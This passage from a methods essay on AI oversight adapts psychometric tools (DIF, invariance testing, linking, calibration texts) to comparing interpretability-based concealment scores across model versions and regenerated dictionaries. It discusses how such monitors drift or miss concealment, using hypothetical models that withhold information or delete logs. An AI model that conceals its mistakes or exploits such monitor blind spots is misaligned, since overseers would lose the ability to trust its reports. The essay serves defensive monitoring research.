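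A clustered bootstrap handles both problems. The overseer draws whole prompt families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Each family keeps all its results, including both versions' responses. The overseer then repeats the analysis on this sample and records the odds ratio. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the recorded ratios is the confidence interval. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a similar procedure with 10,000 resamples, but drew whole SAE features because each one contributed results from many sentences. The resulting intervals were wider than those calculated by treating each result as independent.

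A simpler option is to assign each prompt family at random to one version. This makes the two sets of responses independent but halves the data from each version. The analyst still has to account for similarity within families.

### When the suspects supply the matching score

Matching on a score built from the concepts being tested is circular. If one concept changes, the matching score changes too, which can make the other concepts appear to have shifted in the opposite direction. Scott and colleagues call this pseudo-DIF. In logistic regression, the estimated log-odds shifts for the items in a scale add up to roughly zero, whatever the true shifts are.

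Suppose "withholding information" has a true shift of −0.8 in log odds and the other three concealment concepts have none. The estimates will be roughly −0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With only two concepts, they would be −0.4 and 0.4, and we couldn't tell which concept had changed. If all four had shifted by −0.8, every estimate would be near zero, because comparing concepts with each other can't detect a shift they all share.

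Purification is meant to remove this circularity. The analyst tests every concept, recomputes the matching score without the concept that has the most DIF, and tests again until the set of flagged concepts stops changing. In the example, removing "withholding information" brings the other three estimates back to about zero. The analyst removes only the worst concept each time because, with 10,000 responses per version, even a spurious shift of 0.2 would be statistically significant. Removing every significant concept at once would leave none to match on.

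Some programs keep flagged items but fit a separate curve for each group, so the items still help estimate each respondent's level. That would suit short concept lists, where removing any concept makes the matching less precise.

The evidence for purification is mixed. Scott and colleagues report that it has helped in other fields but is rarely used with health questionnaires, perhaps because the scales are short. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, used simulations to test the common assumption that purification always makes DIF results more accurate, and found that it does not always do so. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that the result may depend on which anchors the analyst starts with, and that later tests can produce too many false positives because they ignore the uncertainty in the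 anchor selection. An overseer could reduce these false positives by choosing anchors on half of the prompt families and testing for DIF on the other half. But Wallin and Huang note that a procedure can settle on a stable set of anchors that are not invariant.

Another check is to rotate the anchors, using each concept in turn as the only reference. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items of equal discrimination, whose true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Treating the items as concepts, and using each as the anchor, gives these results:

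| Anchor | Apparent shifts in concepts 1 to 5 | Error in version B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 |
| Concept 4 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Concept 5 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 | +0.8 |

Every row fits the data equally well. With concept 5 as the anchor, three sound concepts look faulty, and the estimate of how much version B conceals is too high by 0.8. But three of the five anchors agree, which favours the first row. Minimising the total absolute shift also selects the first row, because it sets the median shift to zero.

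This works only if most concepts have not changed. If the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the two unchanged concepts would appear to have shifted by −0.6. Test developers may reasonably expect most of their questions to be sound, but regeneration can replace most of a dictionary even when the model is the same. The overseer could check this assumption by regenerating version A's vocabulary and scoring the same responses with the old and new concepts. No matching is necessary, and the proportion of concepts that shift shows how much DIF comes from regeneration alone.

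### How large a shift has to be

Analysts also measure the size of DIF, but they don't agree on what counts as large. With logistic regression, a common measure is the change in *R*<sup>2</sup>, which reflects how well the model predicts the item, when the analyst adds the group to the model. Scott and colleagues describe two sets of rules. In the first, moderate DIF starts at 0.13 and large DIF at 0.26. In the second, the thresholds are 0.035 and 0.070. A concept with a change of 0.10 would have negligible DIF under the first set and large DIF under the second.

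The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. In the Mantel–Haenszel example, the concept is active 10 points less often in version B at the low level and 20 points less often at the high level. Weighting the levels equally gives an average difference of 15 points. Dorans and Holland describe a related procedure, standardisation, which ETS uses to describe DIF after detecting it with the Mantel–Haenszel method.

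For continuous scores, analysts can use dMACS, which expresses the typical gap between the two versions' expected scores in standard deviations:

$$d_{\text{MACS}} = \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{E_B\left[(\Delta\nu + \Delta\lambda\,\eta)^2\right]}.$$

Δ*ν* and Δ*λ* are the changes in intercept and loading, *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the concept's scores, and *E<sub>B</sub>* is an average over version B's levels of the construct. In the earlier example, the intercept of "withholding information" fell by 0.24 and its loading stayed the same. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, dMACS is 0.24/0.14, or about 1.7.

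Because dMACS squares the gap, it doesn't show the direction of a shift. If another concept's intercept rose by 0.24, it would also have a dMACS of 1.7, but the two shifts would cancel out in the overseer's average of four concepts. An overseer who mainly wants to compare averages should therefore add the signed shifts, and use dMACS to find individual concepts that need attention. Both calculations depend on the anchors, because the changes in intercept and loading do.

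Testing a whole dictionary of 16,384 features at the 5% level would flag about 820 even if none had changed. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* makes the same point about exams, where many flags could be false if the flagging rate is near 5%. Stricter thresholds reduce false flags but miss more real DIF.

### Translated questions and simulated people

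Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, but not to regenerated concept vocabularies. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions behave the same way after translation. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 multiple-choice questions on a range of subjects in 7 languages to 103 models. Each model was a respondent, and each language version of the test was analogous to a vocabulary.

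The ranking of questions by difficulty was moderately stable across languages. For the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean no more agreement than chance. Agreement on discrimination was only 0.19, in a statistical model that estimates both difficulty and discrimination. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, since the estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language. If concept vocabularies behave similarly, equal loadings may be harder to achieve than equal intercepts.

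Dhar and colleagues explain in an appendix that classical DIF methods are awkward here because they compare respondents of equal ability. The language of a test affects how well a model performs overall, which makes equal ability "ill-defined", so the researchers relied largely on comparing rankings. An overseer has much the same difficulty, because a regenerated vocabulary gives no independent way to tell whether two versions have the same level of concealment.

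Dhar and colleagues did, however, test for DIF in difficulty, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They compared the remaining questions with the English versions. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions showed significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rates, at 63% of the mathematics problems and 69% of the multiple-choice questions, and Telugu also reached 63% on the mathematics problems. Among the flagged questions, the average shift was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

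These rates depend on the anchors, which came from the same data as the tests. A translation problem that affected all the anchors equally would count as a difference in ability. The same models also answered in every language, which raises the same independence problem as running one set of inputs through two versions. Even so, the results show that items can keep roughly the same order overall while many shift individually.

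Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, looked for loading differences in personality questionnaires. They gave language models details about real people, including earlier survey answers, and had the models answer as those people. They compared the simulated and real answers using a form of invariance testing based on networks of correlated items.

Some models reproduced the expected five groups of personality items, and giving the models more information about each person made the groupings more similar across models. But in a study that varied this information, no comparison between people and their simulations reached metric invariance, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. Loadings were often stronger for the simulated answers, meaning those answers were more closely tied to the trait than real people's were.

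Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the simulated answers using data from some of the real people. Adjusting each item's average largely removed the differences in average trait scores but barely improved the correlation between real and simulated answers to individual items. Similarly, an overseer who corrected each concept's intercept could make the averages comparable without making the concepts any better at identifying which responses conceal something.

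### One language in two scripts

DIF can also arise within a single model version, when a concept works for some inputs but not others. Karne tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Fixed rules convert text from one alphabet to the other without loss, so both versions of a sentence have the same meaning. The versions therefore match by construction and need no matching score, which avoids the circularity.

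The study used 300 sentences, Google's Gemma 3 27B model and a public set of SAEs. Karne selected features that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and kept those whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". The test was whether the same features were also active on other renderings of the sentence. At layer 53, the latest one tested, the proportions of misses were:

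| Rendering of the sentence | Misses |
|---|---|
| Reworded English | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 34.6% |

The low rates for English and Russian partly reflect the selection, since every feature had already been active on a sentence in each of those languages. This selection doesn't affect the gap between the two Serbian scripts. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), while at layer 16 there was no clear difference. The layer 53 gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, or 1.0 on the delta scale, which is at the border between negligible and moderate. This is an average over many features, and individual ones may do much worse.

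The labels do not show where a feature fails. Two language models each wrote a set of labels, and the gap between the scripts was nearly the same for both sets, so a better labeller alone would probably not remove the gap. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text that the model saw most often in training. This fits the order of the miss rates, but the study did not test it directly. A more general feature might also have been active in place of the one that failed, in which case the model still represented the content.

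This matters for comparisons between versions because the mix of inputs may change. Suppose a concealment feature had the miss rates in the table, and a fifth of the responses that conceal something switched from English to Serbian Cyrillic. The feature would then be active on 87.2% of all responses that conceal something instead of 92.7%, although the model concealed just as much. Keeping the mix of languages fixed prevents this, but the two versions' features may still differ in how well they handle Cyrillic. To check, the overseer could run the same transliterated texts through both versions and see whether the gap between the scripts has changed.

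### When DIF is the change an overseer wants to see

A concept with DIF is not necessarily faulty. ETS gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on their total scores mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question may show DIF if one group knows more geometry.

The same can happen with concealment. Suppose a developer trains version B to stop giving false reassurance, and the training works but doesn't affect other forms of concealment. The average score for "false reassurance" falls from 0.30 to 0.06, while the other three concepts stay at 0.30. When the versions are matched on all four concepts, "false reassurance" shows strong DIF because the matching score mostly reflects the other three. If the overseer removes it as biased, the average of the remaining concepts is 0.30 in both versions, and the report no longer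 shows a real improvement.

The four scores would be the same if the new dictionary's feature for false reassurance simply had a higher threshold. The DIF statistic can't distinguish the two cases, but texts in which human reviewers have already marked false reassurance can help. If the concept's scores on these texts are unchanged, the change is probably in version B's own responses. If the concept now misses passages it used to detect, the measurement is probably at fault.

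Whether the DIF counts as bias also depends on what the overseer wants to measure. The fall is the main finding for an overseer interested in false reassurance itself. If the overseer instead treats the four concepts as interchangeable signs of one general tendency, the fall is a warning that the concepts no longer change together, which a single average would not show.

Reading the flagged concepts' labels probably won't settle the matter. Scott and colleagues report that in education, expert reviews of test items have typically agreed poorly with statistical DIF results. They still recommend expert review, and they describe a simple way to check practical importance by removing the flagged items and seeing how much the results change. In this example, the overseer would report a fall from 0.30 to 0.24 with "false reassurance" included and no change without it, along with the evidence on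 whether the concept still works.

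## Linking two versions when few concepts carry over

Tests of invariance and item bias require concepts that exist in both versions. When regeneration leaves at most two, the overseer has to connect the two sets of scores in another way. Test developers call this linking, and they do it routinely because an exam can't reuse the same questions every year.

One approach uses common items. Suppose this year's mathematics exam repeats 20 questions from last year's. If this year's pupils do better on those 20, they are probably better at mathematics, and any remaining difference in total scores comes from the other questions being easier or harder. Another uses common respondents. The same pupils sit both exams in the same week, so any difference in their scores must come from the exams, and the developers can work out how to convert between the scores.

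Fully regenerating the vocabulary removes the common items, because a new concept may differ from an old one with the same name. Updating the model weakens the link through common respondents, because the two model versions are different respondents even when they process the same input.

However, an overseer can apply both vocabularies to version A's activations on the same input, which is like giving one person both tests.

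### Scoring both versions with both vocabularies

In a crossed design, the overseer scores each version with each vocabulary. Suppose the concealment scores are as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | Version A | Version B | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old vocabulary | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 |
| New vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.24 | +0.02 |
| Change between vocabularies | −0.08 | −0.09 | |

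The overseer originally compared the old vocabulary on version A with the new vocabulary on version B and found a fall of 0.06. But using either vocabulary for both versions shows a rise from A to B.

The fall of 0.06 splits into a model part and a vocabulary part, whose sizes depend on which changes first. Changing the model first gives +0.03 for the model and −0.09 for the vocabulary, while changing the vocabulary first gives +0.02 and −0.08. Averaging the two orders gives +0.025 for the model and −0.085 for the vocabulary.

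The routes differ by 0.01 because the score rises less under the new vocabulary than under the old one. A smaller loading on concealment in the new score would explain this interaction. If one unit of concealment adds 0.6 to the old score and 0.4 to the new one, a rise of 0.05 in concealment adds 0.03 to the old score and 0.02 to the new one.

Three of the four cells are enough for a link through common respondents. Suppose that on version A the old scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the new ones 0.10. Matching the averages and standard deviations converts version B's new score to the old scale:

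$$0.30 + \frac{0.15}{0.10}(0.24 - 0.22) = 0.33.$$

The old vocabulary's actual score on version B is then a check on the conversion. Here it agrees exactly, which real data would not.

The crossed design still requires invariance, because a change along one row reflects concealment alone only if that vocabulary has the same intercept and loading on both versions. But with four old and four new concepts, the overseer now has eight items scored on both versions and can check for invariance by running all the earlier tests on them.

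A vocabulary will usually fit the model it came from better than the other model. If a poor fit lowers scores, the old vocabulary understates concealment in version B and the new one understates it in version A. A rise from A to B under the old vocabulary is then hard to dismiss, because it appears even though the poor fit lowers B's score. A rise under the new vocabulary alone would be much less convincing, because the poor fit could produce it by lowering A's score.

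No published study appears to have filled all four cells for a regenerated concept vocabulary. Several have tested ways to fill the two difficult ones, where a vocabulary is applied to a model it was not made for.

### An old dictionary on a new model

The simplest way to link two versions is to freeze the old dictionary and apply it to the new model's activations. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, took a public dictionary for Google's intact Gemma 3 1B and applied it to the model after setting half of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers how strongly each weight's inputs are active.

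| Model | Variance the dictionary misses | Active features | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| Half removed by magnitude | 7.7% | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Half removed by Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |

After magnitude pruning, the dictionary still captured 92% of the variance, but the number of active features fell by more than half. A concealment score that fell in the same proportion would go from 0.30 to 0.12.

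The result for Wanda looks much better, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep using existing dictionaries on models pruned this way. The perplexities are a reason for more caution. A model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely ones. At 34,020, it has more or less stopped working as a language model. Yet the reconstruction and the number of active features barely changed, so an overseer who relied on those two checks would have noticed very little.

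Good reconstruction is weak evidence in other settings too. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that a dictionary from the unpruned Gemma 2 2B reconstructed the pruned model's activations nearly as well as one trained on those activations. However, in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those for the base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

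Fine-tuning is closer to a normal update than pruning is. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and applied a frozen dictionary throughout. After training on refusals, the activations at a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.980 with the originals, but the lists of feature scores had a similarity of 0.707. For a reasoning task, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

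Chopra argues that because the dictionary is frozen, any change in its output reflects a genuine change in the model's representations. The activations have indeed changed, but the model doesn't necessarily represent a concept more or less strongly. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* that if training rotates or rescales a feature's direction, anything still tuned to the old direction picks up a weaker, stronger or different signal, even if the model represents the feature as cleanly as before. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the old direction picks up cos 30° = 0.87 of the signal, so a score of 0.30 becomes 0.26. The model's behaviour need not change if its later layers have adapted to the rotation.

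Thresholds make this worse. A feature with a threshold of 0.50 scores 0.52 when its input is 0.52, but zero when its input is 0.49.

A compromise is to continue training the old dictionary on the new model. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) further trained a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B on a version of that model adapted to process images. Each feature kept its position in the dictionary. The resulting dictionary left 3.2% of the variance unexplained on mixed images and text, compared with 5.0% for one trained from random weights.

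The overseer can use the feature's place in the list to identify a candidate common item, but the feature's meaning may have changed. Naghashyar and colleagues treat a large rotation as a sign that training has repurposed the feature. To use this sign, an overseer would need a control that shows how far features rotate when the model hasn't changed. One such control is to continue training the dictionary on version A for equally long. The method also works only between checkpoints with the same architecture.

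Starting both dictionaries from the same random seed may also create shared items. Borobia and colleagues trained dictionaries on one model with different seeds, and under 4% of features matched. When they compared an intact model with a lightly pruned one, 50% to 80% matched. The pruning comparisons appear to use the same seed for both dictionaries, which could account for most of this gap, though Borobia and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the comparisons measure real effects of pruning.

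A shared seed might also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survived pruning best. With 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. A rare feature receives few updates, so it may stay near its starting direction, which both dictionaries share.

### Translating one model's activations into another's

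If the activations have rotated, the overseer can try to undo the rotation before applying the old dictionary. Model stitching fits a map

$$h_A \approx P h_B + b$$

from version B's activations to version A's on the same texts. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They then used them to carry over dictionaries, classifiers and steering vectors (directions that change a model's output when added to its activations).

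Transferred dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the target model. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Concealment concepts depend on meaning, so a stitch might carry over "withholding information" but lose "false reassurance".

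Comparing averages raises a more serious problem, because a least-squares fit with a free offset *b* gives the translated activations exactly the same average as version A's on the texts used for fitting. Any linear concept score then has the same average too. If the overseer fitted the map on the test inputs, version B would score 0.30 no matter how much it concealed.

In practice the averages would match only approximately, because Chen and colleagues also train the forward and backward maps to undo each other and because SAE scores are not linear. This does not remove the bias, so the overseer should fit the map on neutral texts that both versions merely read, and use the inputs that might reveal concealment only for the measurement.

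### Dictionaries trained on both versions

A crosscoder avoids translation by learning one dictionary for two models at once. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe it, an encoder takes both models' activations on a text *x* and computes a single score *f<sub>j</sub>(x)* for each feature. Each model has its own directions for the reconstruction:

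$$\hat{h}_A = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d^A_j + b_A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d^B_j + b_B.$$

A feature that only version B uses should have a direction of almost zero length in version A.

The single score is convenient for finding new concepts, but it makes changes in old ones awkward to measure. The crosscoder gives versions A and B the same concealment score on any given text. Only the feature's directions can differ between the versions, and the ratio of their lengths is the same for every text. If version B no longer conceals when it summarises audits but still does elsewhere, no single feature can represent the change. The crosscoder would need one feature for concealment in general and another, found only in version A, for concealment in audits.

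Minder and colleagues identified two further problems in crosscoders trained with an activity penalty. One is complete shrinkage, which can occur when a concept contributes less to one model than to the other. The penalty then pushes the concept's direction in that model to zero, and an overseer might conclude that version B has acquired a tendency that version A already had.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty does not discourage this. Each feature adds its score times the combined length of its two directions. With a score of 1 and directions of length 1, a shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate features, each with one direction, also add a total of 1 + 1 = 2.

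Both problems occurred when Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The penalised crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but many were also present in the base model's activations. A crosscoder that kept only the highest-scoring features in each batch was affected far less, because a duplicate would take up one of the limited places.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models. To counter this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. They reasonably accept this trade-off for auditing,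 where missing a new concept is worse than raising a false alarm. For linking two versions, however, each shared concept wrongly marked as exclusive is one that could have served as an anchor.

Universal SAEs give each model its own encoder, so two models can have different scores for the same concept on the same input. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one on three image models. In each training step, the scores computed from one model's activations had to reconstruct the activations of all three.

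This encourages the models to have similar scores on the same input. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such methods align only the positions of concepts in the list and leave the concepts themselves specific to each model. It proposes a shared dictionary alongside a private one for each model. Its training objective explicitly penalises differences in how strongly a shared concept is active in two models on the same input. That suits finding what the models have in common, but it suppresses those differences, which is a problem for an overseer who wants to measure them.

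A joint dictionary also doesn't link the old vocabulary to the new one. Only 23% to 38% of the concepts in Thasarathan and colleagues' universal dictionary had a match, at a cosine above 0.5, in a dictionary trained separately on one of the models. The overseer would have a third vocabulary and would need to rescore version A with it. The overseer could then compare the versions, but the scores already published for version A would remain unconnected to the new ones.

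### Keeping the definitions and refitting the classifiers

Another option is to fix the definition of each concept and let its direction change. The overseer keeps the labelled examples of "withholding information" and trains a new classifier on each version's activations.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied classifiers for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal to updated versions of two models without refitting the classifiers. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning with small added sets of weights did so in 43% to 54%.

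Large drops were much more common for some concepts than for others. Across all updates, they affected 57% of the cases for private information but 8% for refusal, so an overseer who had validated one frozen concept could not assume that the others still worked.

Refitting recovered most of the lost performance in Duan's study, so the information was usually still there. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), refitting recovered only about half. As reinforcement learning on a coding task progressed, a frozen classifier's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. According to the paper, the gap between the two does not separate rotation from lost information.

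These measures concern ranking, which can stay the same when score levels change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a public update. In 11 of 18 test cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by at least a factor of two. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by less than 0.006.

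If the scores were normally distributed, raising all of them by 1.3 standard deviations would have this effect without changing their order. This is another example of a shifted intercept, and it also shows that a poor fit can raise scores instead of weakening them. The rise under the old vocabulary in the crossed design is therefore less certain than it first seemed.

The distinction also applies to repairs. Duan realigned the updated activations with the old ones without labels, and by the AUC criteria this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that one form of realignment preserved AUC but left the share of flagged harmless prompts wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. Tsatsos (2026) also judged transferred classifiers by AUC in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. According to Shire and Kim, those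 classifiers, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Refitting doesn't make score levels comparable either. The size of a linear classifier's scores depends on how strongly training penalises large weights, and their offset depends on the mix of positive and negative examples. Two refitted classifiers can therefore measure the same concept on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers.

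### Inputs with a known level of concealment

Concept scores can be calibrated with inputs whose level of the construct is known, much as thermometers can be calibrated with ice and boiling water. Shire and Kim came close to this when they reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which returned the share of flagged harmless prompts to its target in all nine cases in the first phase of their study. Like calibrating a thermometer with ice alone, this fixes one point on the scale but not the size of a unit.

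To fix both, the overseer needs texts at two levels. Suppose human reviewers have put together one set of texts with no concealment, which they call level 0, and another with blatant concealment, which they call level 1. Each version reads both sets, and the overseer scores them with that version's own vocabulary:

| | Version A, old vocabulary | Version B, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Texts at level 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
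| Texts at level 1 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Version's own responses | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Estimated concealment | (0.30 − 0.06)/0.60 = 0.40 | (0.24 − 0.06)/0.40 = 0.45 |

Concealment has risen from 0.40 to 0.45, even though the score fell. The calculation uses no common concepts, and neither vocabulary has to work on the other version's activations. It also detects changes that the invariance tests miss, such as all loadings shrinking by the same factor or all intercepts falling in proportion to the loadings.

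The estimate is sensitive to calibration errors. If version B's loading were 0.42 instead of 0.40, its estimated concealment would be 0.43, and the estimated rise would shrink by two fifths. The method also assumes that scores rise in a straight line between the two levels. Scoring a third set of texts at an intermediate level could test this assumption.

As when pairing features on finished texts, the harder assumption is that a concept responds the same way when the model reads an example of concealment as when it conceals something itself. One partial test is to give each version a fact, instruct it to withhold the fact from the user, and confirm from the response that it did. Instructed concealment may still differ from concealment that nobody asked for.

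Known inputs can also define the representation itself. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains classifiers on activations transformed using a set of anchor inputs. A relative representation replaces each raw activation with its similarities to the anchors. If an update rotates all activations together, the cosines between them don't change, so a classifier that uses those cosines keeps working. But if the update changes how the model processes the anchors, every number in the representation changes.

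### Estimating the link when some concepts survive

When a few concepts carry over, two statistical procedures can use them without requiring full invariance. One is to require only partial invariance. The comparison of average concealment then depends entirely on the concepts whose loadings and intercepts the analyst holds equal across the two versions.

At least two such concepts are usually necessary, because a single one can't be checked against another. If each of four concepts had a 75% chance of returning, independently of the others, at least two would return 95% of the time. At the 30% rate that Paulo and Belrose found, at least two would return only 35% of the time with four concepts, but 91% of the time with twelve. These return rates come from dictionaries for an unchanged model, and a concept that returns may not have kept its loading and intercept, so an overseer should probably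 start with more than twelve.

Alignment doesn't require the analyst to decide in advance which concepts are unchanged. It first fits the configural model, with every loading and intercept free. It then sets the versions' averages and variances so that most concepts differ very little and a few differ a lot.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose every loading is 1 and the average scores of four concepts change by −0.24, 0, 0 and 0. If *d<sub>j</sub>* is the change for concept *j*, and *c* is the change in concealment, the method chooses *c* to minimise approximately

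$$\sum_j \sqrt{|d_j - c|}.$$

Setting *c* to zero gives 0.49, while setting it to the average change of −0.06 gives 1.16. By this method, therefore, concealment has not changed and one concept has shifted. Minimising squared differences would have given −0.06 and spread the shift across all four concepts.

If two of the four concepts had changed by −0.24, setting *c* to 0 or to −0.24 would give the same total, so the method would not identify which value is correct. Like anchor purification, alignment depends on most concepts being unchanged. Alignment is more useful with many groups, such as a long series of versions, where one unusual vocabulary stands out against the rest.

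Both procedures need pairs of matching concepts to start, which the crossed design supplies. Once the overseer has scored both versions with both vocabularies, each of the eight concepts has scores for both versions, and either procedure can help decide which concepts to trust.

### Links across many versions

Developmental psychologists have to change their tests as children grow because the same underlying trait appears in different behaviour at different ages, which is called heterotypic continuity. An aggressive toddler may bite, while an aggressive teenager is more likely to threaten people or spread rumours. A questionnaire that asked about biting at every age would make aggression seem to almost disappear by adolescence.

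Models may change in a similar way. An early version might conceal a mistake by leaving it out of a summary, while a later version with access to a computer might conceal one by deleting a log file. A vocabulary fixed at the early version would miss the deletion. If every concept stayed the same, the scores would look comparable but cover less and less of the construct.

Developers of school tests use vertical scaling to put scores from different ages on one scale. Tests for neighbouring ages share some questions, which the developers use to link each test to the next. An overseer could likewise keep some concepts from each vocabulary in the next, retire those that no longer apply, and add new ones.

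Errors accumulate along a chain of links between versions. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of 0.01, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.03. A bias of 0.01 in the same direction at every link is worse, because it adds up to 0.09.

Anchors can also drift. A repeated exam question becomes easier once it leaks or teachers start to cover it in class, so pupils appear to have improved. Calibration texts could end up in a model's training data, and a later version might process them as familiar tests rather than as examples of concealment. It helps to keep the texts private and to check that several independent sets produce the same result. When a judge model changes, the 200-call anchor audit in Zhang and Yang's study serves a related purpose.

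The alternative to a chain is to apply the original vocabulary to every new version, but it may fit worse each time. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, provides some evidence from a simpler setting, a fraud detector that looks for unusual card transactions. Ozechi took the five features of a transaction that mattered most according to the original model's explanation, replaced them with typical values, and measured how much a newer model's score changed. Ozechi then repeated the test using the top five features from the newer model's own explanation.

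The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new ones, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of five random features. The gap between old and new did not widen over four successive periods. On this evidence, the loss of effect from using an old explanation stays roughly the same with each update.

That is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. The newer models were trained on all the data so far, so at least 60% of their training data had also been used to train the original model. The explanations also ranked fixed columns of data, such as the details of a transaction, whose meaning didn't depend on the model. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) illustrates a worse outcome for counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would reverse a decision. As the boundary between the two decisions gradually rotates, a change that would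 have reversed the decision at the start can stop doing so.

An overseer can measure the change both through the chain and directly, then compare the results. If nine links in a chain show concealment rising by 0.10 since the first version, but applying the original vocabulary directly to the latest version shows a rise of 0.02 on the same scale, either the chain has drifted or the original vocabulary no longer covers how the model conceals. Scoring texts that show the newer forms of concealment with the original vocabulary can help decide which, because it will give them low scores if it has become too narrow.

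## Whether invariance is needed before comparing

Survey researchers who compare dozens of countries rarely find full invariance. Some methodologists blame the invariance requirement rather than the surveys. If they are right, an overseer could compare concept scores from two vocabularies without most of the tests psychometricians recommend.

### The argument that invariance must come first

The standard argument assumes that a construct causes the scores on its items. For example, people who trust political institutions in general give higher ratings to both parliament and the courts. Under the linear model, two groups' average scores can differ because of the intercepts, the loadings or the construct. Attributing the whole difference to the construct therefore assumes that the intercepts and loadings are equal across the groups, and that assumption needs testing.

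Many methodologists accept this argument. *The dire disregard of measurement invariance testing in psychological science* calls equivalent measurement essential for meaningful comparisons, and Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared".

The premises are hard to dispute if the linear model holds, but they support only the weaker conclusion that an overseer has to know how the intercepts and loadings in the two versions are related. The overseer can know this even if they differ. In the earlier calibration example, version B had a smaller loading than version A, and the overseer could still tell that concealment had risen. Invariance is the special case in which the scores need no conversion. Survey researchers seldom have respondents whose level of trust they know independently, so they usually have to rely on the intercepts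 and loadings being equal.

### When the answer depends on the definition

In *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject the requirement for a different reason. Nobody observes a construct directly, so a "true difference" between two groups has no meaning until someone chooses a rule for calculating it from the items. Under full invariance the choice hardly matters, because all the usual rules agree. Without full invariance the rules disagree, but each still gives a well-defined comparison. Similarly, a treatment that helps some patients more than others still has an average effect, although its size depends on how researchers weight the patients.

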